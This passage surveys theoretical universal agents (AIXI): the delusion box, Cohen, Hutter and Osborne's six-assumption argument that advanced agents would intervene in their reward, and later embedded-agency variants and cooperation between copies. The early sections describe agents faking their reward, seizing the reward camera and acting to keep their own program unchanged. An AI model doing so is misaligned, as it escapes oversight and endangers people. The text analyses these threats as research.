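Ring and Orseau compare this agent with three others. The first has a goal defined by its observations, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. If the goal takes 20 steps of real work but a sequence of three observations would satisfy it, the agent uses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{3-20}$, about 1 in 130,000. The second agent seeks to predict its observations, so it programs the box to send something predictable. The third, a knowledge-seeking agent, has no lasting use for the box, because it can learn nothing new about the world from its own program.

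These are informal arguments, which Ring and Orseau call "statements" instead of theorems. Their statement about the knowledge-seeker is about an agent that already knows how its environment works, and they only expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

The reward maximiser can falsify its reward and leave its other observations intact, while the goal-seeker and the predictor have to give up accurate observations of the environment. Those observations are useful to the reward maximiser if it has something to protect. Ring and Orseau argue that if the environment can also rewrite the agent's program, then under some simplifying conditions an optimal reward maximiser behaves like an agent whose only goal is to keep its program unchanged.

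### An argument from six assumptions

The delusion box was designed to be easy to reach. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that advanced agents would also find a way to control their reward in the real world. In their example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. All past data fit both the hypothesis that the reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that it is the number the camera sees. The agent can test which is correct by holding a card with a "1" on it in front of the camera. If the second hypothesis is correct, the agent can secure its reward by keeping control of the camera.

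The argument rests on six assumptions.

1. The agent generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no large built-in bias towards the intended hypothesis.
4. An experiment that separates the two hypotheses costs little under either.
5. With a rich enough set of actions, an achievement is probably possible if no conceivable theoretical argument rules it out.
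6. An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in a game that it is possible to win.

AIXI satisfies the first assumption because it considers every computable hypothesis, and it satisfies the second by definition. Whether it satisfies the third depends on the reference machine. If the camera hypothesis takes 20 more bits to describe than the intended one, it starts out about a million times less likely. Both hypotheses predict the past data equally well, so that data cannot change this ratio.

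The third and fourth assumptions therefore both have to hold. Suppose that the discount factor is 0.99 and the box shows 0.8 on average. Suppose also that, if the intended hypothesis is true, the test with the card loses the reward of one step, which lowers the value by 0.008. If the camera hypothesis is true, the test raises the value from 0.8 to nearly 1. AIXI should then run the test only if the probability of the camera hypothesis exceeds about 4 per cent. If the probability were one in a million, AIXI would never run it, for the same reason that it can fail to find the best policy elsewhere. The threshold is lower if the discount factor is closer to 1 or the test loses less reward, and an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal would eventually run the test.

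The fifth assumption is about the world, not the agent. An agent that can only choose chess moves may have no way to reach its camera. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* makes this point about agents with restricted actions, but adds that internet access could make many complex actions available. The sixth assumption is plausible for an agent that understands its opponents, but no theorem guarantees that AIXI would win in any particular environment.

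In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and colleagues wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival. They reasoned that such an agent could always use more resources to protect its reward from interference.

The notes to *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview, include the objection that trained systems may not pursue reward. Training uses reward to adjust a system's behaviour, and the resulting system may have other aims. The objection does not apply to AIXI, which maximises reward by definition, but it weakens inferences from AIXI to trained systems.

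One remedy that Cohen and colleagues discuss is myopia, which works directly through the discount weights. An agent that counts only the next reward gains nothing from a ten-step plan to reach the camera, but it also gives up every useful plan that takes ten steps.

### Goals about the world

Replacing the reward with a utility function over histories does not generally remove the incentive to tamper. Histories consist of actions and observations, and the agent can program the delusion box to produce whatever observations give high utility. A designer could assign low utility to every history in which the agent programs the box, but would need to know in advance which actions amount to tampering, and that depends on the environment.

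In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposes that the utility function evaluate the agent's model of the world instead of its observations, and presents this as the natural way to avoid self-deception. An agent that values an intact vase has no reason to give itself a false picture of one, because it predicts that the picture will not protect the vase. The method requires an accurate model, but Hibbard argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

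For AIXI, accuracy about percepts is not enough, because its hypotheses are programs and its definition does not specify which part of a program's memory represents a vase. The utility function would need a rule that finds the vase in any program, however it describes the world. Two programs can also produce the same percepts forever, even though one simulates a room containing a vase and the other only generates pictures of it. No observation changes their relative weight, so the reference machine permanently influences how much each counts. On-policy convergence does not help, because it concerns only percepts. If the rule wrongly identifies the second program's picture data as a vase, the agent again has a reason to fake the picture.

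## The boundary between agent and environment

Whatever its goal, AIXI treats its own actions as inputs from outside the world it predicts. It assigns probabilities only to percepts, and it plans as if it will be free to choose every later action. An agent that also predicts its own actions can learn that its hardware may fail, or that its opponent is a copy of itself. But it is harder to guarantee that such an agent learns, and the agent may reject a good plan because it does not expect to carry it out.

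### Damage that AIXI cannot learn about

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) discusses a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, an example that Samuel Alexander suggested. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's computer, so the robot sometimes takes an action it did not choose. Wyeth calls this action corruption.

Suppose each visit to a contaminated room lasts ten steps. Cleaning gives a reward of 1, dropping a container gives 0, and radiation turns half of the robot's attempts to clean into drops. The robot therefore earns about 5 per visit, although it could earn 6 by working outside. If its history records the actions it actually carried out, AIXI correctly learns that cleaning always gives 1 and dropping always gives 0. It then plans to clean ten times, expects a total of 10 and goes back into the room. More experience does not help, because the error is in AIXI's forecast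 of its own actions, and it never revises its assumption that it controls them.

The outcome is different if the history records the actions the robot intended. An intention to clean then gives a reward of 1 only half the time, and AIXI can learn this like any other fact about its environment. Wyeth and Hutter used this idea to define "hardened AIXI", which ignores the recorded actions and works out at every step what it would have chosen, given its percepts so far. If the corruption is computable, hardened AIXI does as well as ordinary AIXI would in an environment with the corruption built in. In the example, it learns to expect 5 from a visit and stays outside. A practical approximation could still mistake its own error for corruption if it has more computing time than it had before and works out a different action for an earlier step.

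### The anvil problem

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made this boundary a central part of their criticism of AIXI. Nate Soares, and later Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, argued that a real agent is part of the world and runs on hardware that the world can change. As Wyeth summarises their case, AIXI cannot reason about an environment that alters its source code. It also has unlimited computing power, whereas a real agent is smaller than the world that contains it and cannot compute everything that happens there.

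The best-known illustration is the anvil problem, in which a robot that runs AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. AIXI's hypothesis class contains environments in which dropping the anvil leads to a reward of 0 forever, or to no further percepts. But AIXI has never seen the result, and it cannot infer it from the fact that the computer produces its choices, because no hypothesis in its class represents that fact.

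*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) considers Hutter's reply that a human supervisor could lower the reward slightly when AIXI starts to lift the anvil, or raise it when AIXI moves away from the rim of a volcano. AIXI would then avoid these dangers without understanding what death is. Bensinger objects that some dangers give no warning until it is too late. The supervisor has to recognise a danger before the agent meets it, because a punishment after the anvil has fallen teaches the agent nothing.

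Experience could supply part of the missing knowledge. Before giving the robot powerful motors, engineers could harmlessly disturb its computer and let it observe the effects. A hardened agent would then give more weight to environments in which physical damage to the computer changes what the robot does. The physical laws of those environments would also imply that an anvil causes permanent damage.

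Wyeth gives a similar reply to Soares's "Heating Up" game, in which a box holds ten prizes and lets each agent take one. An agent can break the box open and take all ten, but this requires a very long computation. A thermometer in the box detects heat from the agent's hardware and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Soares argued that AIXI could never consider that thinking for longer would heat it up. Wyeth answers that an approximation of AIXI that controls which computations run on its hardware would learn their effects, including heat, the same way it learns the effects of any other action. Wyeth thinks a better example would have the heat make the agent take actions it did not intend, as radiation does in the robot example.

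Wyeth does not think the theory of AIXI can directly address limited computing power, since an agent with unlimited power never needs a calculator or a notepad. The variants below address the narrower question of how an agent with unlimited computing power should act if it is part of the world it predicts.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

The most direct change is to apply Solomonoff's method to the whole history, actions included. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses the term "universe" for a hypothesis $\lambda$ that gives probabilities for both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent's belief is a mixture of universes, $\rho(h) = \sum_\lambda w(\lambda)\,\lambda(h)$. When the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$, the weights change:

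$$w(\lambda \mid ha) = w(\lambda \mid h)\, \frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)} .$$

AIXI applies the same rule to percepts but never to its own actions. Here, the agent's own choice is evidence about the world.

Suppose that a robot does not know which of two factories built it and considers both equally likely. Robots from factory A work well, and 90 per cent of them run a self-test. Robots from factory B work badly, and 10 per cent of them run it. The test has no benefit and lowers a robot's reward by 0.2, from 1 to 0.8 for robots from A and from 0.2 to 0 for robots from B.

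| Decision rule | Expected reward with the test | Expected reward without it |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on the action | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Intervene on the action | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Under evidential decision theory, the robot conditions on running the test, which raises the probability that it came from factory A to 0.9 and makes the test look attractive. Causal decision theory instead treats the choice as an intervention from outside, which leaves the probability of each factory at 1/2, so the robot skips the test, as AIXI would.

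Intervening seems right here, because the test cannot change where the robot was built. The evidential argument also weakens once the robot knows that it would choose by the same rule whichever factory had built it, since its decision to run the test then gives it no evidence about which factory did. The case for conditioning is stronger when another agent runs the same program, as in the prisoner's dilemma discussed below.

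### Planning one step or the whole sequence

An agent that predicts its own actions must also decide how to treat its later choices. In 2015, Tom Everitt, Leike and Hutter extended evidential and causal decision theory to sequences of actions. In one evidential version, the agent plans the whole sequence but conditions on each action only when the plan reaches it, while in another it conditions on its entire future policy at once.

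Another option is to choose only the current action and let the mixture predict the rest:

$$a_t \in \arg\max_{a} Q_\rho(h_{<t}, a) ,$$

where $Q_\rho(h_{<t}, a)$ is the expected discounted sum of all future rewards if the agent takes action $a$ now and then behaves as $\rho$ predicts. A one-step planner still cares about distant rewards, but does not assume that it will control its later actions.

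Predicting its own actions protects an agent only if it uses those predictions when it plans. In the radiation example, a robot that plans the whole sequence expects a total of 10 from a visit, even if it has a joint mixture, because it plans to clean at every step for a reward of 1 each time. A one-step planner predicts that it will drop a container about half the time, so it expects 5 and stays outside.

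### When the joint mixture fails to learn

In their 2025 paper on embeddedness failures, Wyeth and Hutter study an agent they call joint AIXI. It plans the whole sequence, but it predicts percepts using the ordinary universal mixture over complete histories. No program can generate the agent's actions, so even if the environment is very simple, the history comes from a process outside the agent's hypothesis class. The usual convergence theorem therefore does not apply.

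Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. They show that in an environment that gives a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0, there is a sequence of actions for which the joint mixture never settles on the correct prediction of the reward. This follows from the earlier theorem that the unnormalised universal predictor can fail to learn that every second bit repeats the one before it. Here the action is the first bit of each pair and the reward is the second.

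Joint AIXI's probability for the whole sequence of correct rewards therefore tends to 0. If it gives the correct reward a probability of at most 0.9 on 50 occasions, the probability of that sequence is below 0.6 per cent. The sequence's probability under AIXI's own mixture never falls below the prior weight of the true environment, because the mixture takes the actions as inputs and does not have to predict them.

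Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence, so the theorem does not prove that the agent itself fails. They also show that if the environment is deterministic and never stops producing percepts, the probability that the normalised mixture gives to the correct next percept converges to 1, whatever actions the agent takes. This result does not show that the agent learns as quickly as AIXI. They doubt that it extends to random environments, but the question remains open.

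Their paper also describes a mixture that converts each hypothesis about histories into a rule for predicting percepts from actions, then averages these rules. A rule's weight depends only on how well it predicts percepts, so an unpredictable action does not lower it. The mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that either AIXI's mixture or joint AIXI's mixture gives it. Some of the rules use past actions as evidence about the environment, but they gain weight only if they predict percepts well. The mixture may be harder to approximate, because a lower semicomputable distribution over histories can have conditional probabilities that are not lower semicomputable.

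### Self-AIXI

In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, proposed an agent that replaces most of AIXI's planning with predictions of its own behaviour. Self-AIXI has two separate mixtures. The first is the usual mixture $\xi$ over environments, which it updates on percepts. The second, $\zeta$, is a mixture over policies, which it updates on its own actions. At each step it takes the action

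$$a_t = \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t}, a) ,$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}$ is the expected value of taking action $a$ now and following $\zeta$ afterwards.

The agent takes the best action at each step, so according to its beliefs about the environment, it behaves at least as well as $\zeta$ predicts. The improved action enters the history and $\zeta$ learns to predict it, so the agent's next choice improves on a better prediction of its own behaviour. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, also trains a network to predict the moves that its search finds, and uses that network to guide further searches.

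Catt and colleagues also tested an approximation of Self-AIXI against an approximation of AIXI in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two.

"Self-Predictive Universal AI" proves that Self-AIXI's value converges in expectation to AIXI's, measured by the shared belief $\xi$. One of the proof's two assumptions about the agent itself is that the class of policies contains Self-AIXI's own policy. The paper gives no example of such a class, but later work uses reflective oracles to provide one.

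The other assumption, which the paper calls "sensible off-policy", limits how badly the agent can misjudge situations it does not enter. Let $\Delta(h)$ be the difference between the best achievable value after $h$ and the value of $\zeta$, both under $\xi$. The condition is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \sum_e \xi(e \mid ha)\,\Delta(hae)\Big] \leq (1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(hae)\big], \qquad 1+\alpha < \frac{1}{\gamma} ,$$

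where the right-hand side averages over the actions that the agent actually takes. The paper states the condition for Self-AIXI's own policy, but the proof needs it for the predicted policy $\zeta$. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected gap after the worst action may be at most 11 per cent larger than the average gap after the actions taken. At 0.99, the margin is about 1 per cent.

Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds except in exotic cases. Wyeth calls it "reasonable off-policy" but objects that it is "inscrutable and essentially assumes the conclusion".

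### Sink or swim

Wyeth illustrates the problem with an example suggested by another researcher, who writes as Diffractor. An agent on an island would prefer to live on a neighbouring one. It swims well enough to reach the other island easily, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown.

Suppose staying gives a reward of 0.5 at every step and the jump itself gives 0. Once in the water, the agent gets a reward of 1 forever if it swims and 0 forever if it sinks. The discount factor is 0.9. AIXI plans to jump and then swim, which has a value of 0.9, so it jumps. Self-AIXI instead predicts what it will do in the water. If it expects to swim with probability $s$, jumping has a value of $0.9s$, and it jumps only if $s$ is above about 0.56.

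At $s = 0.4$, jumping has a value of 0.36, and the agent stays put. It would swim if it jumped, because swimming is the better action in the water. But the agent never enters the water, so it never sees itself swim and has no reason to change its prediction. An incorrect belief about an untried action can trap AIXI in a similar way, but here the agent already knows how the environment works and is wrong only about its own behavior.

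The example violates the condition on Self-AIXI. On the island, the best achievable value is 0.9 and the predicted value of staying is 0.5, a gap of 0.4. In the water, the best value is 1 and the predicted value is 0.4, a gap of 0.6. The second gap is 50 per cent larger than the first, but the condition allows at most 11 per cent.

Planning the whole sequence would solve this problem, but it would also make the agent return to the radioactive room. Neither method is better in general. An agent should trust its later actions if it will be free to choose them, but not if something else may control them.

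Random exploration can also replace the off-policy condition in the proof. *A Model-Free Universal AI* adds a constant exploration rate to Self-AIXI, which makes the agent's forecasts become accurate for every short sequence of actions. The agent on the island eventually jumps and finds out that it swims, but it may also randomly choose to sink.

### Predicting returns directly

The same 2026 paper introduces AIQI, short for Universal AI with Q-Induction, which has no model of the environment. For each action, it predicts the return, which is the discounted total of future rewards. It usually takes the action with the highest expected return and sometimes acts at random.

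1. AIQI considers returns over a fixed number of steps $H$ and rounds them down to one of $M$ levels.
2. It cannot observe the return of an action until $H$ steps later. It therefore divides time into $N$ interleaved series of steps, with $N \geq H$, and uses a separate predictor for each series.
3. Each predictor is a Bayesian mixture that learns from the returns that followed earlier steps in its own series.
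4. AIQI takes the action with the highest predicted return, except that it picks an action at random with probability $\tau$.

The main theorem gives parameters for which the agent's value eventually stays within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, with probability 1. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent can use 66-step returns, 1,000 levels, 104 predictors and one random choice in every 1,000 steps. The first predictor handles steps 1, 105, 209 and so on. Each cycle is 38 steps longer than the returns, and the proof uses these extra steps to check the predictions for short sequences of actions that the agent might have taken instead.

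AIQI's returns depend on its own later actions, so it must predict itself. The theorem requires the class of return predictors to contain the correct one for AIQI's own policy. Reflective oracles satisfy this requirement if the environment is also computable with the oracle.

Predicting returns also makes it harder to learn from someone else's behaviour. Suppose the agent has watched another swimmer jump into the water many times, swim across one time in ten and sink otherwise. AIQI learns that a jump is worth about 0.09 and stays on the island. AIXI can learn from the same history that swimming works, and then plan to swim. *A Model-Free Universal AI* proves more generally that in some classes of environments, AIQI fails to learn the best policy from another agent's history, although a different policy succeeds. AIXI succeeds at this task whenever any policy does.

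### Self-reflective AIXI

Wyeth combines joint prediction with one-step planning in an agent called self-reflective AIXI. Its mixture includes every distribution over histories that a program can compute with a reflective oracle. The agent's own policy is computable with the oracle, so its actions no longer put the history outside the mixture's class. If the environment is also computable with the oracle, the agent's forecasts of percepts and actions become accurate on the histories that occur.

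The agent can therefore learn about action corruption without recomputing its past choices. If every action still has at least some fixed positive probability of being taken under the corruption, the agent's estimate of each action's value converges to the correct value, which accounts for possible corruption of later actions.

This works better for some kinds of corruption than for others. If an action that gives a reward of 1 and an action that gives 0 are swapped 10 per cent of the time, the agent picks the first and earns 0.9 on average. If the controls are always crossed, it still picks the first action, because it compares the actions as if the robot will carry out whichever it picks. The robot then carries out the second and earns 0. Hardened AIXI would learn that the controls are crossed and pick the other action. Wyeth considers the self-reflective agent's choice fairly reasonable,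 because a decision theory should identify the action the agent wants if it has control.

With a reflective oracle, it makes little difference whether the agent has one joint mixture or separate mixtures for itself and its environment. Wyeth shows that the two options give beliefs that agree up to a constant factor. An agent that starts with separate mixtures can therefore approximately learn that it is part of the world, and an agent that starts with a joint mixture can learn that it is not. The negative theorem about joint AIXI shows that this is not true of ordinary mixtures.

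Wyeth also asks what happens if the agent reads its own source code. It might become nearly certain of its next action and would then have to evaluate alternatives that it considers almost impossible. The calculation never divides by zero, because the mixture gives every finite history a positive probability. But it is an open question how the agent behaves when some of these probabilities become extremely small.

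The post's main optimality theorem was meant to solve the sink-or-swim problem. It stated that an agent in a deterministic environment is nearly optimal if it is sufficiently confident that it will keep choosing by the same rule. Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof does not account for the agent underestimating the value of actions it does not take, and Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

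The island example shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent gives 99 per cent probability to the correct hypothesis about its own policy, which predicts that it will stay. The remaining 1 per cent goes to hypotheses in which it often jumps and then sinks. When the agent evaluates jumping, it conditions on having jumped. The correct hypothesis gave jumping probability 0, so that hypothesis loses all its weight, and the agent expects to drown. The agent therefore stays, which confirms its prediction. The same happens even if its initial confidence is 99.9999 per cent.

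### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, from late 2025, develops joint prediction into a theory of several agents that predict one another. Its embedded Bayesian agents use a mixture of universes and condition on their own actions. Some plan the whole sequence, and others plan a fixed number of steps, then predict their own later behaviour.

The convergence theorem applies only if the agent's class of universes includes the true one. That universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on its prior. Adding the missing universe to the class may not be enough, because the new prior may change the agent's behaviour and therefore the true universe. The paper solves this in two ways. It extends the reflective-oracle approach to universes, and it proves that there exists a "reflective universal inductor", a universal predictor that programs in its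 own class of hypotheses may consult.

The theory also explains why an agent's own actions might be evidence about others. AI systems may come from the same base model, or agents may develop similar solutions to the same problem. The paper measures the connection between a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$ by

$$S = \log_2 \frac{w(\pi, \nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)} ,$$

where $w(\pi,\nu)$ is the prior weight of the universe that combines them. Suppose that the environment consists of one other agent, and that each of 100 policies has a prior probability of 1 per cent. If the agent gives probability 1/2 to the other agent being an exact copy, and otherwise considers the two policies independent, a universe with two copies of a given policy has a weight of 0.00505. Independent beliefs would give it 0.0001, so $S$ is about 5.7 bits.

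The bound on the agent's total prediction error is lower by the same 5.7 bits if the other agent is a copy, and one bit higher if it is not. The paper proves that linked beliefs predict at least as well as independent ones on average, but this average is taken under the linked prior itself. The result therefore supports using linked beliefs only if one already expects such similarities between agents. A simplicity prior gives more weight to such similarities, because two copies of one program have a shorter description than two unrelated programs.

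### Cooperation between copies

The paper applies the theory to a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same agent. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its choice as an intervention assumes that the other will cooperate with some probability $q$, whatever it chooses itself. It expects $2q$ from cooperating and $1 + 2q$ from defecting, so it always defects, and two such agents get 1 each.

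An embedded agent considers what its own choice implies about the other. Let $c$ be the probability that the other agent is a copy, and let $p$ be the probability that an unrelated agent would cooperate. The expected rewards are

$$\text{cooperate: } 2c + 2(1-c)p, \qquad \text{defect: } 1 + 2(1-c)p .$$

The terms with $p$ are the same, so the agent cooperates if $c$ is above 1/2.

In the paper's repeated version, the agents care only about the current round and do not know at first that they are copies. Suppose that both start with $c = 0.1$. They defect in the first round, but choosing the same action makes it more likely that they are copies. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection,

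$$c = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9\,m_k} ,$$

where $m_k$ is the prior probability that an unrelated agent would have defected in all $k$ rounds. Suppose that 5 per cent of the prior is on agents that always defect, and that half of the others stop defecting in each round. After three rounds $c$ is about 0.40, and after four it is just above 0.50. Both agents cooperate in the fifth round and in every later one. With an initial $c$ below about 4.8 per cent, they would never have reached 1/2 and would have defected forever.

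An opponent that is not a copy can exploit this form of cooperation only once. If it defects while the agent cooperates, the agent gets 0 instead of 1 in that round. The defection also refutes the copy hypothesis, so the agent defects from then on.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls the resulting pattern of behaviour a subjective embedded equilibrium. It has two conditions.

- Each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what its action implies about the other agents.
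- Each agent's beliefs match the actual probabilities of the histories that the agents produce.

The paper proves that embedded agents that plan the whole sequence approach such an equilibrium in repeated games where they see each other's actions. They need a prior that gives positive weight to the true universe and positive probability to every finite history. If the agents instead treat their policies as independent, their play approaches that of an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

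The second condition does not restrict beliefs about actions that nobody takes. Once both agents always cooperate, neither tests its belief that if it defected, the other would too. That belief may be correct for true copies, but two unrelated agents could also keep cooperating because they wrongly believe they are copies. A dogmatic prior can keep an agent following a bad policy in the same way, through a threat the agent never tests.

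The paper therefore defines a stricter "embedded equilibrium", in which all agents share a distribution that specifies how their policies are related, and so what each agent should expect if it deviates. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the distribution links the two policies, an agent that deviates from mutual cooperation by defecting should expect a reward of 1 instead of 2, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If the policies are independent under the distribution, the agent should expect 3 for defecting, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. The game and the agents' behaviour are the same in both cases, so observing the agents play cannot show which distribution is correct.
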